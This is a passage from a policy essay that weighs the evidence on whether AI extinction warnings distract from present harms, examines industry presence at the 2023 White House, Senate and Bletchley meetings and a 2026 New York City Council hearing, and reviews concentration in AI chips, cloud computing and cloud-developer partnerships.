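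A bigger limitation is that the headlines moved opinions about existential risk by only about a quarter of a point out of five, and so small an effect could hardly displace much concern about present harms. Years of interviews, films and Senate hearings might do more. The control group had also lived through the publicity of 2023, so the experiment could only measure the effect of five more headlines on people who had already heard the warnings.

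Hoes and Gilardi's title makes a stronger claim than their results section, which reports no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes is about right to say, in a University of Zurich statement, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes much further and concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, interprets the result more carefully, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

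### When people have to choose

Participants in the Zurich experiments could give every risk a ten. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some of them to rank outcomes and to sign a petition, but based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. A person whose ratings of present harms stay the same might still rank those harms lower against other risks, or give less to a charity that works on them.

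Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to find out which messages would make the public most likely to demand AI regulation, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they worry about extinction themselves. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

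Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics". This overstates their results, because existential risk came last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

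The categories also make existential risk look a little weaker than it is. The fear that somebody will use AI to make a virus would presumably fall under weapons of mass destruction, which ranked higher. The lowest-ranked category was closer to the idea of AI itself getting out of control.

Polls that ask about each worry separately find smaller differences between them. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. They put concern about losing control of AI at a similar level, around 60% in various polls. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that August found that 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% that it could be used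 to stir up political chaos. People seem willing to say they are worried about all of these things, and extinction ranks last only when they have to choose.

Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure whether hearing about extinction weakened people's response to a message about jobs, so their message test didn't test distraction. Researchers could test it better by combining the two designs, showing some participants extinction headlines and then asking everyone to divide a fixed sum among several AI problems.

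Still, the test makes it less likely that extinction warnings distracted the general public, because a message that moves so few people can hardly have drawn many away from other problems. Search data also suggest this. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through two years of extinction warnings and rose only in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose death became a leading example of the harm chatbots might do.

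### Editors, funders and lawmakers

None of this settles whether extinction warnings distract institutions. In the Zurich experiments, Hoes and Gilardi chose what people read, a choice editors ordinarily make. The experiments therefore could not detect whether editors drop stories about present harms to make room for stories about extinction.

Lawmakers also differ from the average survey participant. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranks AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. They argue that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions largely decide the policy. If so, the effect on legislation depends on whether extinction warnings distract a few hundred legislators, officials and advisers, and nobody has run the experiment on them.

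Studies of news coverage show which AI risks outlets report, but don't test whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to identify the harms reported in 42,853 English-language articles from outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal rights, content safety and cognition. Existential risks came fifth of six, ahead of environmental ones. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers used different categories to study six countries and found that socioeconomic and environmental risks got the most coverage. Right-leaning American outlets gave most attention to malicious use.

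This is strong evidence against the idea that the press writes about little except extinction, but weaker evidence against displacement, because the researchers measured how common each risk was and not whether more stories about one meant fewer about another. The articles span the spring of 2023, so someone could use them to check whether coverage of present harms fell, or grew more slowly than expected, when extinction was in the headlines. Paywalls also limit the evidence. They are part of the reason the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted for the 27-country study, and several of the newspapers that officials read most have them.

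There is much less evidence on funding and legislation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive money. This makes a collapse in their funding unlikely, but they might have grown faster without competition from work on extinction risk. No published study appears to compare what foundations gave to each cause before and after 2023 in a way that could show whether this happened.

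Swoboda and colleagues offer examples of what lawmakers have done. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. The California outcome is the reverse of what the distraction claim predicts. But these are selected cases, and a critic could select others. There seems to be no systematic count of bills, provisions or hearing time that tests whether attention to extinction reduced attention to anything else.

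According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But its committee also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

### When attention is zero-sum

Swoboda and colleagues also set out the distraction argument premise by premise. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but their reconstruction is useful. On their account, critics think that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write proposals about future AI. The other premise is that if it has these effects, it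 distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether existential-risk talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Swoboda and colleagues' best answers are about causes. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in policy on their industries while playing down the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that executives owe their influence mostly to the power and resources they already have. A critic of concentrated power could readily accept this conclusion, giving up part of the claim about authority but keeping the first claim, about power itself.

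They are less convincing on whether companies steer the debate towards the future. As evidence that OpenAI had another strategy, they cite whistleblowers' allegation that it used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. But a company can do this while talking publicly about extinction. Nick Clegg, whom they mention earlier, is a better counterexample. As Meta's president of global affairs, he argued that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculation about the future. At least one of the largest companies has therefore made the distraction argument itself, presumably because it saw some advantage in it.

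The central question is whether attention to one problem always takes attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues think it often doesn't. They argue that existential risk covers many possible routes to disaster, so discussing it can draw attention to other risks of AI, and that rules against current harms may also make extinction less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that AI's present harms to society could make other existential risks worse. If so, even people who care only about extinction have a reason to work on present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues list independent audits, transparency and liability as policies that would help with both present harms and extinction risk, though they warn that campaigns about present harms could stall at minor measures like age limits on chatbots.

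Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. Someone worried about discrimination might want developers to remove bias from their training data, which on some views of existential risk would do nothing to reduce that risk. Companies could also distract people by talking only about future systems and playing down current harms, and legislators could write rules that apply only once AI reaches some future capability. More generally, attention to one risk takes attention from the other when the resource is fixed and the remedies don't overlap. A committee with ten hearings a year has to choose between an hour on superintelligence and one on hiring software, but a law requiring independent audits could cover both.

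Even proof that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms would not show how large the risk of extinction is. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument gives no compelling reason to make existential risk a lower priority. They are right, but the argument's failure doesn't show that the risk deserves a high priority either. Two legislators could agree that each hour of hearings on extinction takes half an hour away from hearings on discrimination, and still disagree about whether that is too much because they disagree about how likely extinction is.

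## Closed-door policy forums and the civil-society objections

Legislators and officials learn much of what they know about AI from the people they invite to talk about it. In 2023, the American and British governments held several meetings on AI in which the heads of AI companies featured prominently, and unions, civil-rights groups and AI Now objected. These meetings are useful for testing the authority claim because journalists and the organisers recorded most of the guests, formats and results.

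The authority claim is that officials come to believe AI poses a danger that only its builders understand, consult those builders as experts, and then choose remedies from what the builders have offered to do. A guest list can show that officials consulted the builders, but not why they did so or whether the advice changed anything.

### The White House, the Senate and Bletchley Park

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House summary (2023) names nine other senior officials and no other guests, though President Biden dropped by. The group discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, and how to test the systems and protect them from attackers. The officials' list of risks included national security, civil rights, privacy and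 jobs, but not extinction. The officials based their interest in these guests on market position, citing "the role these CEOs and their companies play in America's AI innovation ecosystem".

The executives agreed that AI needed better safeguards and promised to keep talking. The more substantial measures in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) can't have come out of the meeting, because officials announced them beforehand. The measures included $140 million for seven research institutes and draft rules, open to public comment, on the government's use of AI. Seven developers also volunteered their models for a public test at a hackers' conference.

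Voluntary measures then became the pattern. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records that seven companies made non-binding safety promises to the White House in July, and eight more in September. This fits the last step in the chain, where governments choose from what companies offer. A more mundane explanation is that a president can get promises from companies without going through Congress.

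Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine "AI Insight Forums" on 13 September. He thought ordinary hearings, in which senators ask the questions, wouldn't work for such a complex subject. According to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*, he wanted "the best of the best sitting at the table" while senators "just listen". Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported that only Schumer and his three co-hosts could question the guests and that the event would last at least six hours. The press and the public could not attend.

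More than 65 senators attended the first forum. FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer’s first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators* lists national security, privacy, bias, high-risk uses of AI and its effects on work among the topics. When Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand. Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023) reports that he also found agreement on federal support for innovation and on guardrails against bias. Such propositions are easy to agree on because they don't commit anyone to a particular rule.

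The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that his representative, Matt Clifford, had said only 100 people could attend because the venue was small. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration there. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reports that 11 of the organisations attending, one in ten of the participants, later objected to the summit. On those figures, governments made up roughly a quarter of the participants, and companies, universities, international bodies and campaigners made up the rest.

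Of the three meetings, only Bletchley clearly took its agenda from existential-risk framing. Sunak had warned beforehand that "humanity could lose control of AI completely", and the summit concentrated on frontier models. In the declaration, governments agreed to keep discussing how to deploy AI safely. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models. This counts somewhat against the authority claim, because a government with its own testers relies less on a company's word, though the testers still need the company to give them access.

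### The objections to Bletchley

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) names AI Now, Mozilla, Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories. Marcus, who had signed the pause letter in March, announced in *The UK AI Summit* that he had signed this one too.

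The signatories complained of a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", which is roughly the authority claim. They wanted ministers to deal with dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and the squeeze on artists and small businesses as a few large companies gain power. They argued that solving these problems would lay the foundations for managing later risks, and that the communities most exposed to harm should have an equal place in the discussions.

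A minister could reply that British employment law can deal with the dismissal of a warehouse worker in Leeds without the agreement of 28 countries, whereas a model that people can use from anywhere perhaps requires such agreement. This is a decent defence of the agenda for a two-day summit, but it is weakened by the government's failure to hold a meeting of similar stature about employment law.

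Eleven organisations that attended the summit objected afterwards, saying it did the world a disservice by concentrating on potential future risks. In the AlgorithmWatch article *AI Safety Summit*, Marsh argued that Britain could have chosen another approach and didn't need to give its full support to the focus on frontier risks.

Soon after the summit, AI Now's directors, Myers West and Kak, made the case to a wider audience in an *Atlantic* essay, *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*. The essay quotes Sunak's warning and the extinction statement of May 2023, and contrasts them with some uses of AI that already cause harm. Algorithms have contributed to decisions that wrongly denied people health coverage or kept them in custody. The Israeli military has used AI to select targets in Gaza. Employers have used emotion-recognition software, which rests on flawed science, to decide whom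 to hire.

These examples support an objection about expertise, which is better than the one about authority. Insurers, courts, armies and employers made the decisions in these examples, and the head of a frontier laboratory may know very little about any of those institutions. A group of AI executives, however honest, lacks the expertise needed to discuss who gets health coverage.

### Who came to the Senate

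Some of the sharpest criticism of Schumer's first forum came from inside the Senate. Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed-door sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for making law and asked why even the press couldn't come in. The advocacy group Fight for the Future also objected. TNN Support's *Private AI summit with senators, titans of tech garners controversy* (2023) counted 14 chief executives among the 22 guests. That count may slightly overstate the industry's presence, since Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, is also a chief executive.

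Schumer had promised to bring business, civil rights, defence, research, labour and the arts together in one room, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum* (2023). He did so at the first forum, where the guests included Wiley, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler and the AI researchers Deborah Raji and Rumman Chowdhury. The later forums were broader. By Miller's count, 44 of the 108 guests at the first six forums came from industry and nearly 40 from civil society.

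A more detailed comparison is possible using the names in Miller's tracker and, for the first forum, those in news accounts collected by CDIA, a trade association. The counts below include investors and former company heads under industry.

| Forum | Guests | Companies and investors | Trade associations | Unions | Researchers, campaigners and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (general) | 22 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
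| Seventh (transparency and copyright) | 19 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Eighth ("doomsday scenarios") | 17 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Ninth (national security) | 21 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The companies don't seem to have received extra invitations because of fears of extinction. They had 7 of the 17 places at the doomsday forum and 7 of 19 at the copyright forum, or 10 of 19 if their trade associations count. Their share was higher at the general and national security forums. The numbers are small, and Schumer's staff may have chosen guests for balance, so this is only weak evidence against the authority claim. In the critics' favour, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a guest at the doomsday forum, but neither had one at the copyright forum, where the journalists' union complained about the use of news articles to train models.

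Schumer opened the doomsday forum by asking all 17 guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe from AGI. Stuart Russell told Miller that the people who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter, and that he was a little surprised senators had invited them. Russell had signed the pause letter and was recalling a closed meeting, so his account may be partial. If it is accurate, much of the industry in that room was downplaying the danger, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies gain their standing by emphasizing it.

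The broader forums also had a smaller audience. Apart from the four hosts, Miller lists only two senators who attended any part of the doomsday forum. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, a guest at the fourth forum, welcomed the greater variety but was unhappy that the unbalanced first session was probably the most visible. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply to the pause letter, also attended the fourth forum, where 16 guests shared two hours. She wrote back "EVERYTHING" when Miller asked what else she would have liked to discuss.

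Lawmakers also get advice from their own staff. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards catastrophic risks and towards rules that suited the leading labs. Defenders answered that the funder doesn't direct the fellows' work and that Congress is short of technical staff. A fellow who writes memos for a year probably has more influence than a guest who speaks for five minutes. Politico reported that December that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to fund another group of AI fellows, so people worried about extinction weren't the only ones paying for staff.

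### The roadmap and the shadow report

The forums led to a 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which Schumer and his co-hosts published on 15 May 2024 (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). Five days later, AI Now and its allies released a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. EPIC (2024), a privacy group that helped write it, says 53 organisations and advocates backed it. According to Axios' *Shadow AI report released* (2024), they argued that a legislative process with "industry in the driver's seat" would fail the public and worsen AI's existing harms. They wanted regulation and democratic accountability to shape innovation and stop the industry from consolidating further.

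Groups whose leaders had attended the forums were also dissatisfied. The racial-justice group Color of Change, whose president had been a guest at the session on privacy and liability, is listed among the contributors to Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver’s Seat* (2024). Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a guest at the same session, hoped that the forums had at least left senators better informed, but his organisation found that the roadmap played down or omitted key public-interest values. According to Lawfare, Schumer replied that he had never meant the roadmap to produce legislation itself. He wanted it to inform the committees, which he hoped would write bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of the year. In October 2026, KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) still described Congress as inactive on AI.

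Of the roadmap's recommendations, the one on funding is the most likely to reflect who attended the forums. Company guests had asked for public research funding at the second forum and for "big bets on AI" at the ninth, where Matthew Biggs, the only union leader present, objected to spending billions on something so uncertain. In the roadmap, the senators recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence.

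However, the senators took the figure from a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, which had reported in 2021, two years before Schumer held the forums. Schmidt attended the first and ninth forums, but the episode is good evidence only that industry influences policy, not that it did so through the forums. The companies also didn't need to invoke extinction to make their case. At the forum on national security, Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in about 450 words, and then put his first questions to Schmidt.

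### New York and Washington in 2026

The New York City Council reversed most of Schumer's format at its hearing on 5 October 2026. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath in front of the press, and elected officials asked the questions. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come after the office of Council Speaker Julie Menin warned they could face subpoenas. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it.

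Menin cited the companies' own warnings to justify summoning them. In CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*, she said that if they could speak about the threats from their technology and call for regulation, they could come to City Hall and answer to New Yorkers. The industry's alarm gave politicians a reason to cross-examine it, which is a counterexample to the authority claim.

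Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". That was a bit unfair, because Malo Bourgon, who runs a non-profit devoted to the extinction problem, had said much the same about Schumer's question in 2023. She had better reason to be annoyed about liability. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), the companies gave no direct answer about legal liability when a model causes a death or serious financial harm, though Alice Friend of Google did say that whatever is illegal without AI is still illegal with it.

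The hearing supports the critics in another respect, because even a council that distrusted the companies turned to their former employees to explain the danger. The outsiders who drew the most attention were Jacob Coxon, Alex Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who between them had worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They harshly criticized their former employers, and Coxon said that the current path could end in human extinction, but their authority came from having worked on the systems.

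New York socialists objected to the whole arrangement in DSA Tech Action's *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), a guide for people who wanted to testify. They complained that Menin had given the companies "the spotlight on how to regulate their own technology" and then introduced weak bills. They wanted the Council to hear about electricity prices, police facial recognition, surveillance-based pricing, and software that monitors workers. Whether the bills were weak is debatable, since one of the ten would let people harmed by AI sue developers in certain circumstances, and the same bill or a companion measure would require outside validation of some systems before they could be deployed in the city. The guide also explains how any resident could testify in person, online or in writing, which Schumer's forums did not allow.

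President Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed six days before the hearing, was much closer to the 2023 meetings. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with him. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers. The accord lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems as the dangers. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet to work out standards themselves.

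The accord fits the end of the authority claim's chain better than anything from 2023, because the remedy consists entirely of things the companies agreed to do. But it fits the beginning badly. Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", according to KSAT, so it is hard to believe that he deferred to the companies out of fear. His dislike of regulation is enough to explain why he would let them police themselves.

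The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that economists and AI researchers also tend to leave the public out. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she points to a July 2026 statement in which more than 200 of them called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, and mentioned society only as a beneficiary. She proposes a worldwide online consultation, followed by citizens' assemblies if time allows. But she thinks only the AI companies have the reach to run the consultation quickly enough, so her plan starts with an appeal to Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

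### How to tell whether attendance mattered

To show that attendance changed an outcome, researchers would have to trace a guest's proposal into a legal text. They could compare the written statements that several guests submitted with the roadmap and later Senate bills, looking for requests that nobody had made before. They could also compare the senators who attended the first forum with the third of the Senate who missed it, although senators already interested in AI were presumably more likely to attend.

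Influence is easier to trace in New York because the Council had drafted its bills before the hearing and invited companies and residents to testify at the same proceeding. Comparing drafts will show whether the Council narrows the right to sue in a way that only a company suggested, or adds a rule on surveillance pricing that only residents asked for.

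## AI Now's computing-power report and the evidence on chips and cloud

In May 2023, White House officials invited four chief executives to a meeting because of their companies' role in American AI. That year AI Now published two reports on what gives companies such a role, which contain its main evidence that a few firms control AI.

### "Confronting Tech Power"

Kak and Myers West (2023), in *Confronting tech power*, argued that the largest technology companies have three advantages in AI. First, the companies that watch the most people online have the best data for building consumer products, and they buy other companies to get more of it. Second, they own the expensive computers that run large models. Start-ups rent these computers and mostly compete to be bought by the same companies, so Kak and Myers West called them "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". Third, American politicians treat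 AI companies as assets in a race with China, and so come to see the companies' dominance as national strength.

In one of their examples of such an advantage, Microsoft threatened in March 2023 to restrict customers' access to its Bing search data if they used it to develop rivals to GPT-4. A company that supplies something its competitors need can limit how much they compete with it.

The political advantage is more mixed than Kak and Myers West suggested. They wrote that governments want to boost these companies and never restrain them. But because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was a strategic asset, the US government had already barred it from selling its best products in China, and the company lost a large market.

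The report came out two weeks after the pause letter, which Kak and Myers West cited as an example of anxiety about large models. They argued that this anxiety, like the excitement, reinforces the idea that the models are a scientific turning point (the authority claim), and that the hype diverts energy to "far-off hypotheticals" (the distraction claim). One fact in the report lends the authority claim some support: OpenAI refused to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI gave safety as one of its reasons, so it did use talk of danger to justify withholding information from rivals and outside researchers. But it also cited competition, and it might well have kept the same secrets without mentioning safety.

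Kak and Myers West used "Big Tech" mainly for Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. That list leaves out Nvidia, which dominates its own market more than any of the five dominates cloud computing. AI Now's second report, published that September, corrected the omission.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

In *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) traced the supply of compute from the factory to the customer. They observed that larger models had so far been better, so competitors needed the newest chips. Training a large model on older chips would cost at least 33 times as much. A shortage of machines at any point in the chain could therefore shut out a newcomer, even one with excellent researchers.

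The chain starts with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on silicon. Its position gives power to governments as well as to ASML, because Dutch export controls require the company to get permission to repair some of its equipment in China.

Three companies then make the most advanced chips: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung and Intel. Vipra and Myers West put TSMC's share of the revenue at 70–80% and said the other two were about a year behind. Industry estimates for 2025 gave TSMC roughly 70% of all contract chipmaking, which includes simpler chips. The main barrier to entry is the capital needed to build a factory, which cost about $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion by 2023. Vipra and Myers West warned that costs were growing faster than the chip market and that eventually even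 a monopolist might not recover them. Demand for AI has since made the market grow much faster, which has reduced that danger, but factories have not become cheaper to build.

Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC to make them. Its closest rival, AMD, also uses TSMC, so a company that wants to challenge Nvidia has to compete with it for capacity in the same factories.

Software also protects Nvidia from competitors. Developers program its chips through a platform called CUDA, which works only with Nvidia hardware and had about four million users by May 2023. People write software libraries for CUDA because most AI developers have Nvidia chips, and developers buy Nvidia chips because the libraries run on them. A rival can therefore design a faster chip and still lose the sale, because the customer would have to rewrite its code and retrain its engineers. In 2023 AMD had a chip that was supposedly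 better than Nvidia's older A100 in many respects, but AMD's software was far behind Nvidia's.

Developers have ways to avoid CUDA. PyTorch, the programming framework that Meta developed and gave away, runs on several kinds of chip. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have designed chips, and Google trained its Gemini models on its own. But as of January 2025, these companies only rented their chips out through their own clouds, so a developer who switched from Nvidia to one of them became more dependent on a cloud provider. Amazon's programming tools, for example, work only with Amazon's chips.

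The cost of building data centres helps protect cloud providers from new competitors. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, almost all of it for cloud and AI. Providers also secure promising AI companies as customers by giving them discounts and investment early on, sometimes before they have a product. A customer who later wants to leave may have to pay an egress fee, a charge for moving data out of a provider's cloud. These fees are small for a company with a website, but they may deter a company with vast stores of training data from leaving.

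Nvidia doesn't like the cloud providers' power either. It gave a smaller company, CoreWeave, early access to its H100 chips and invested $100 million in it. CoreWeave then borrowed $2.3 billion with the chips as security, and Microsoft signed a deal, potentially worth billions, to rent machines from it. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, thus entered the cloud market against three of the richest companies in the world. This is not quite healthy competition, because CoreWeave had help from an even more dominant supplier.

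Nobody can give comparable market shares for data, and AI Now's claim about data is the weakest of its three. Models learn mostly from text that developers copied from the public web. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), roughly the text of 112 million novels. OpenAI and Anthropic had no search engine or social network when they built their first models, yet they overtook companies that had one. Owning such a service may matter more in future, because developers have already used much of the public web and sites such as Reddit have begun to restrict copying. Google can still use YouTube, and Meta can use public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Vipra and Myers West also worried about Google's access to Gmail and Google Drive, and they proposed banning companies from training models on data that consumers provided for another purpose.

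### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. Ten firms with 10% each give an index of 10 × 10², or 1,000, while a monopoly gives 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight. Under American merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

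Estimates for 2025 generally gave Nvidia 80% or more of AI chip sales. An 80% share alone contributes 6,400 points to the index. The other firms could add at most 400, if one company had the remaining 20%, so the index would be at most 6,800. Sales figures leave out the chips Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. But if counting these cut Nvidia's share to 60%, Nvidia would still contribute 3,600 points. Its share would have to fall to about 42% before its contribution dropped below 1,800.

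The result for cloud computing is less clear. Industry estimates for mid-2025 gave Amazon about 30% of the world market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The squares of these shares are 900, 400 and 169, which add up to 1,469. No other provider had more than about 4%, so the remaining 37% could add at most 148 points. The total is roughly 1,500 to 1,600, which is below the threshold.

| Market | Largest shares | Index |
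|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
| Contract chipmaking, 2025 | TSMC about 70% | at least 4,900 |
| AI chips, 2025 | Nvidia about 80% | 6,400–6,800 |
| Cloud, world, 2025 | Amazon 30%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | about 1,470–1,620 |
| Cloud, Britain, 2024 | Amazon and Microsoft 30–40% each | at least 1,800 |

The worldwide figure for cloud understates concentration because it counts companies that aren't real alternatives for the same customer. A hospital in Leeds, for example, is unlikely to move its records to Alibaba. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of British customers' spending. Even without Google, those shares add between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the concentration index. The claim that cloud computing is highly concentrated therefore holds for Britain but is doubtful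 for the world as a whole. Both sets of figures cover ordinary storage and computing as well as AI, though, and newer companies like CoreWeave have a larger share of the AI business than of the rest.

The index also can't show whether a firm abuses its position. Nvidia's 80% market share could come from locking customers in or from making the best chips, and on the evidence above, Nvidia does both.

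### What the partnership contracts contain

Cloud providers and AI developers appear as separate companies in market-share figures, but contracts tie them together. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships. Its technology staff described the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The sums below come from public reporting.

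| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | at least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion |

The staff call this arrangement circular spending. A cloud provider buys a stake in a developer, and the developer spends much of the money on renting the provider's machines. According to published figures, Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. The provider gets a stake in the developer and a large customer that helps pay for its data centre. One provider noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, the provider could resell the machines' capacity or use it itself. An ordinary investor in a start-up has no such protection. This helps explain why a few cloud companies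 have been able to finance AI on a scale that few others would risk.

The providers received other benefits besides shares. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service until the model was available on its partner's cloud. Partners shared technical plans and, in some cases, exchanged engineers. According to the FTC, one provider described the information it received as a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need. All three providers also develop their own models, so they could learn from companies they compete with.

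Leaving a cloud partner could be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. A developer that later wanted to switch providers would face similar work, on top of any spending it had already promised.

The documents also show what happened to companies without a partner. In 2023 one provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods but couldn't sign long contracts. Another document contains a complaint that a few large customers were "hoarding" scarce chips by using a disproportionate share of them at steep discounts. The evidence supports AI Now's argument about start-ups, though it comes from a severe shortage, and FTC staff say they don't know whether the first provider's position has improved. It also suggests that the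 biggest AI developers are more than barnacles, because they could get steep discounts from the cloud providers.

Investment also did not always bring control. Amazon and Google, rival cloud providers, both held stakes in Anthropic, but their shares reportedly carried no votes. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. Since the staff finished their work, OpenAI has also signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon, so Microsoft is no longer its only cloud provider. The exclusive arrangements that most worried the staff have loosened, but commitments to future spending have grown.

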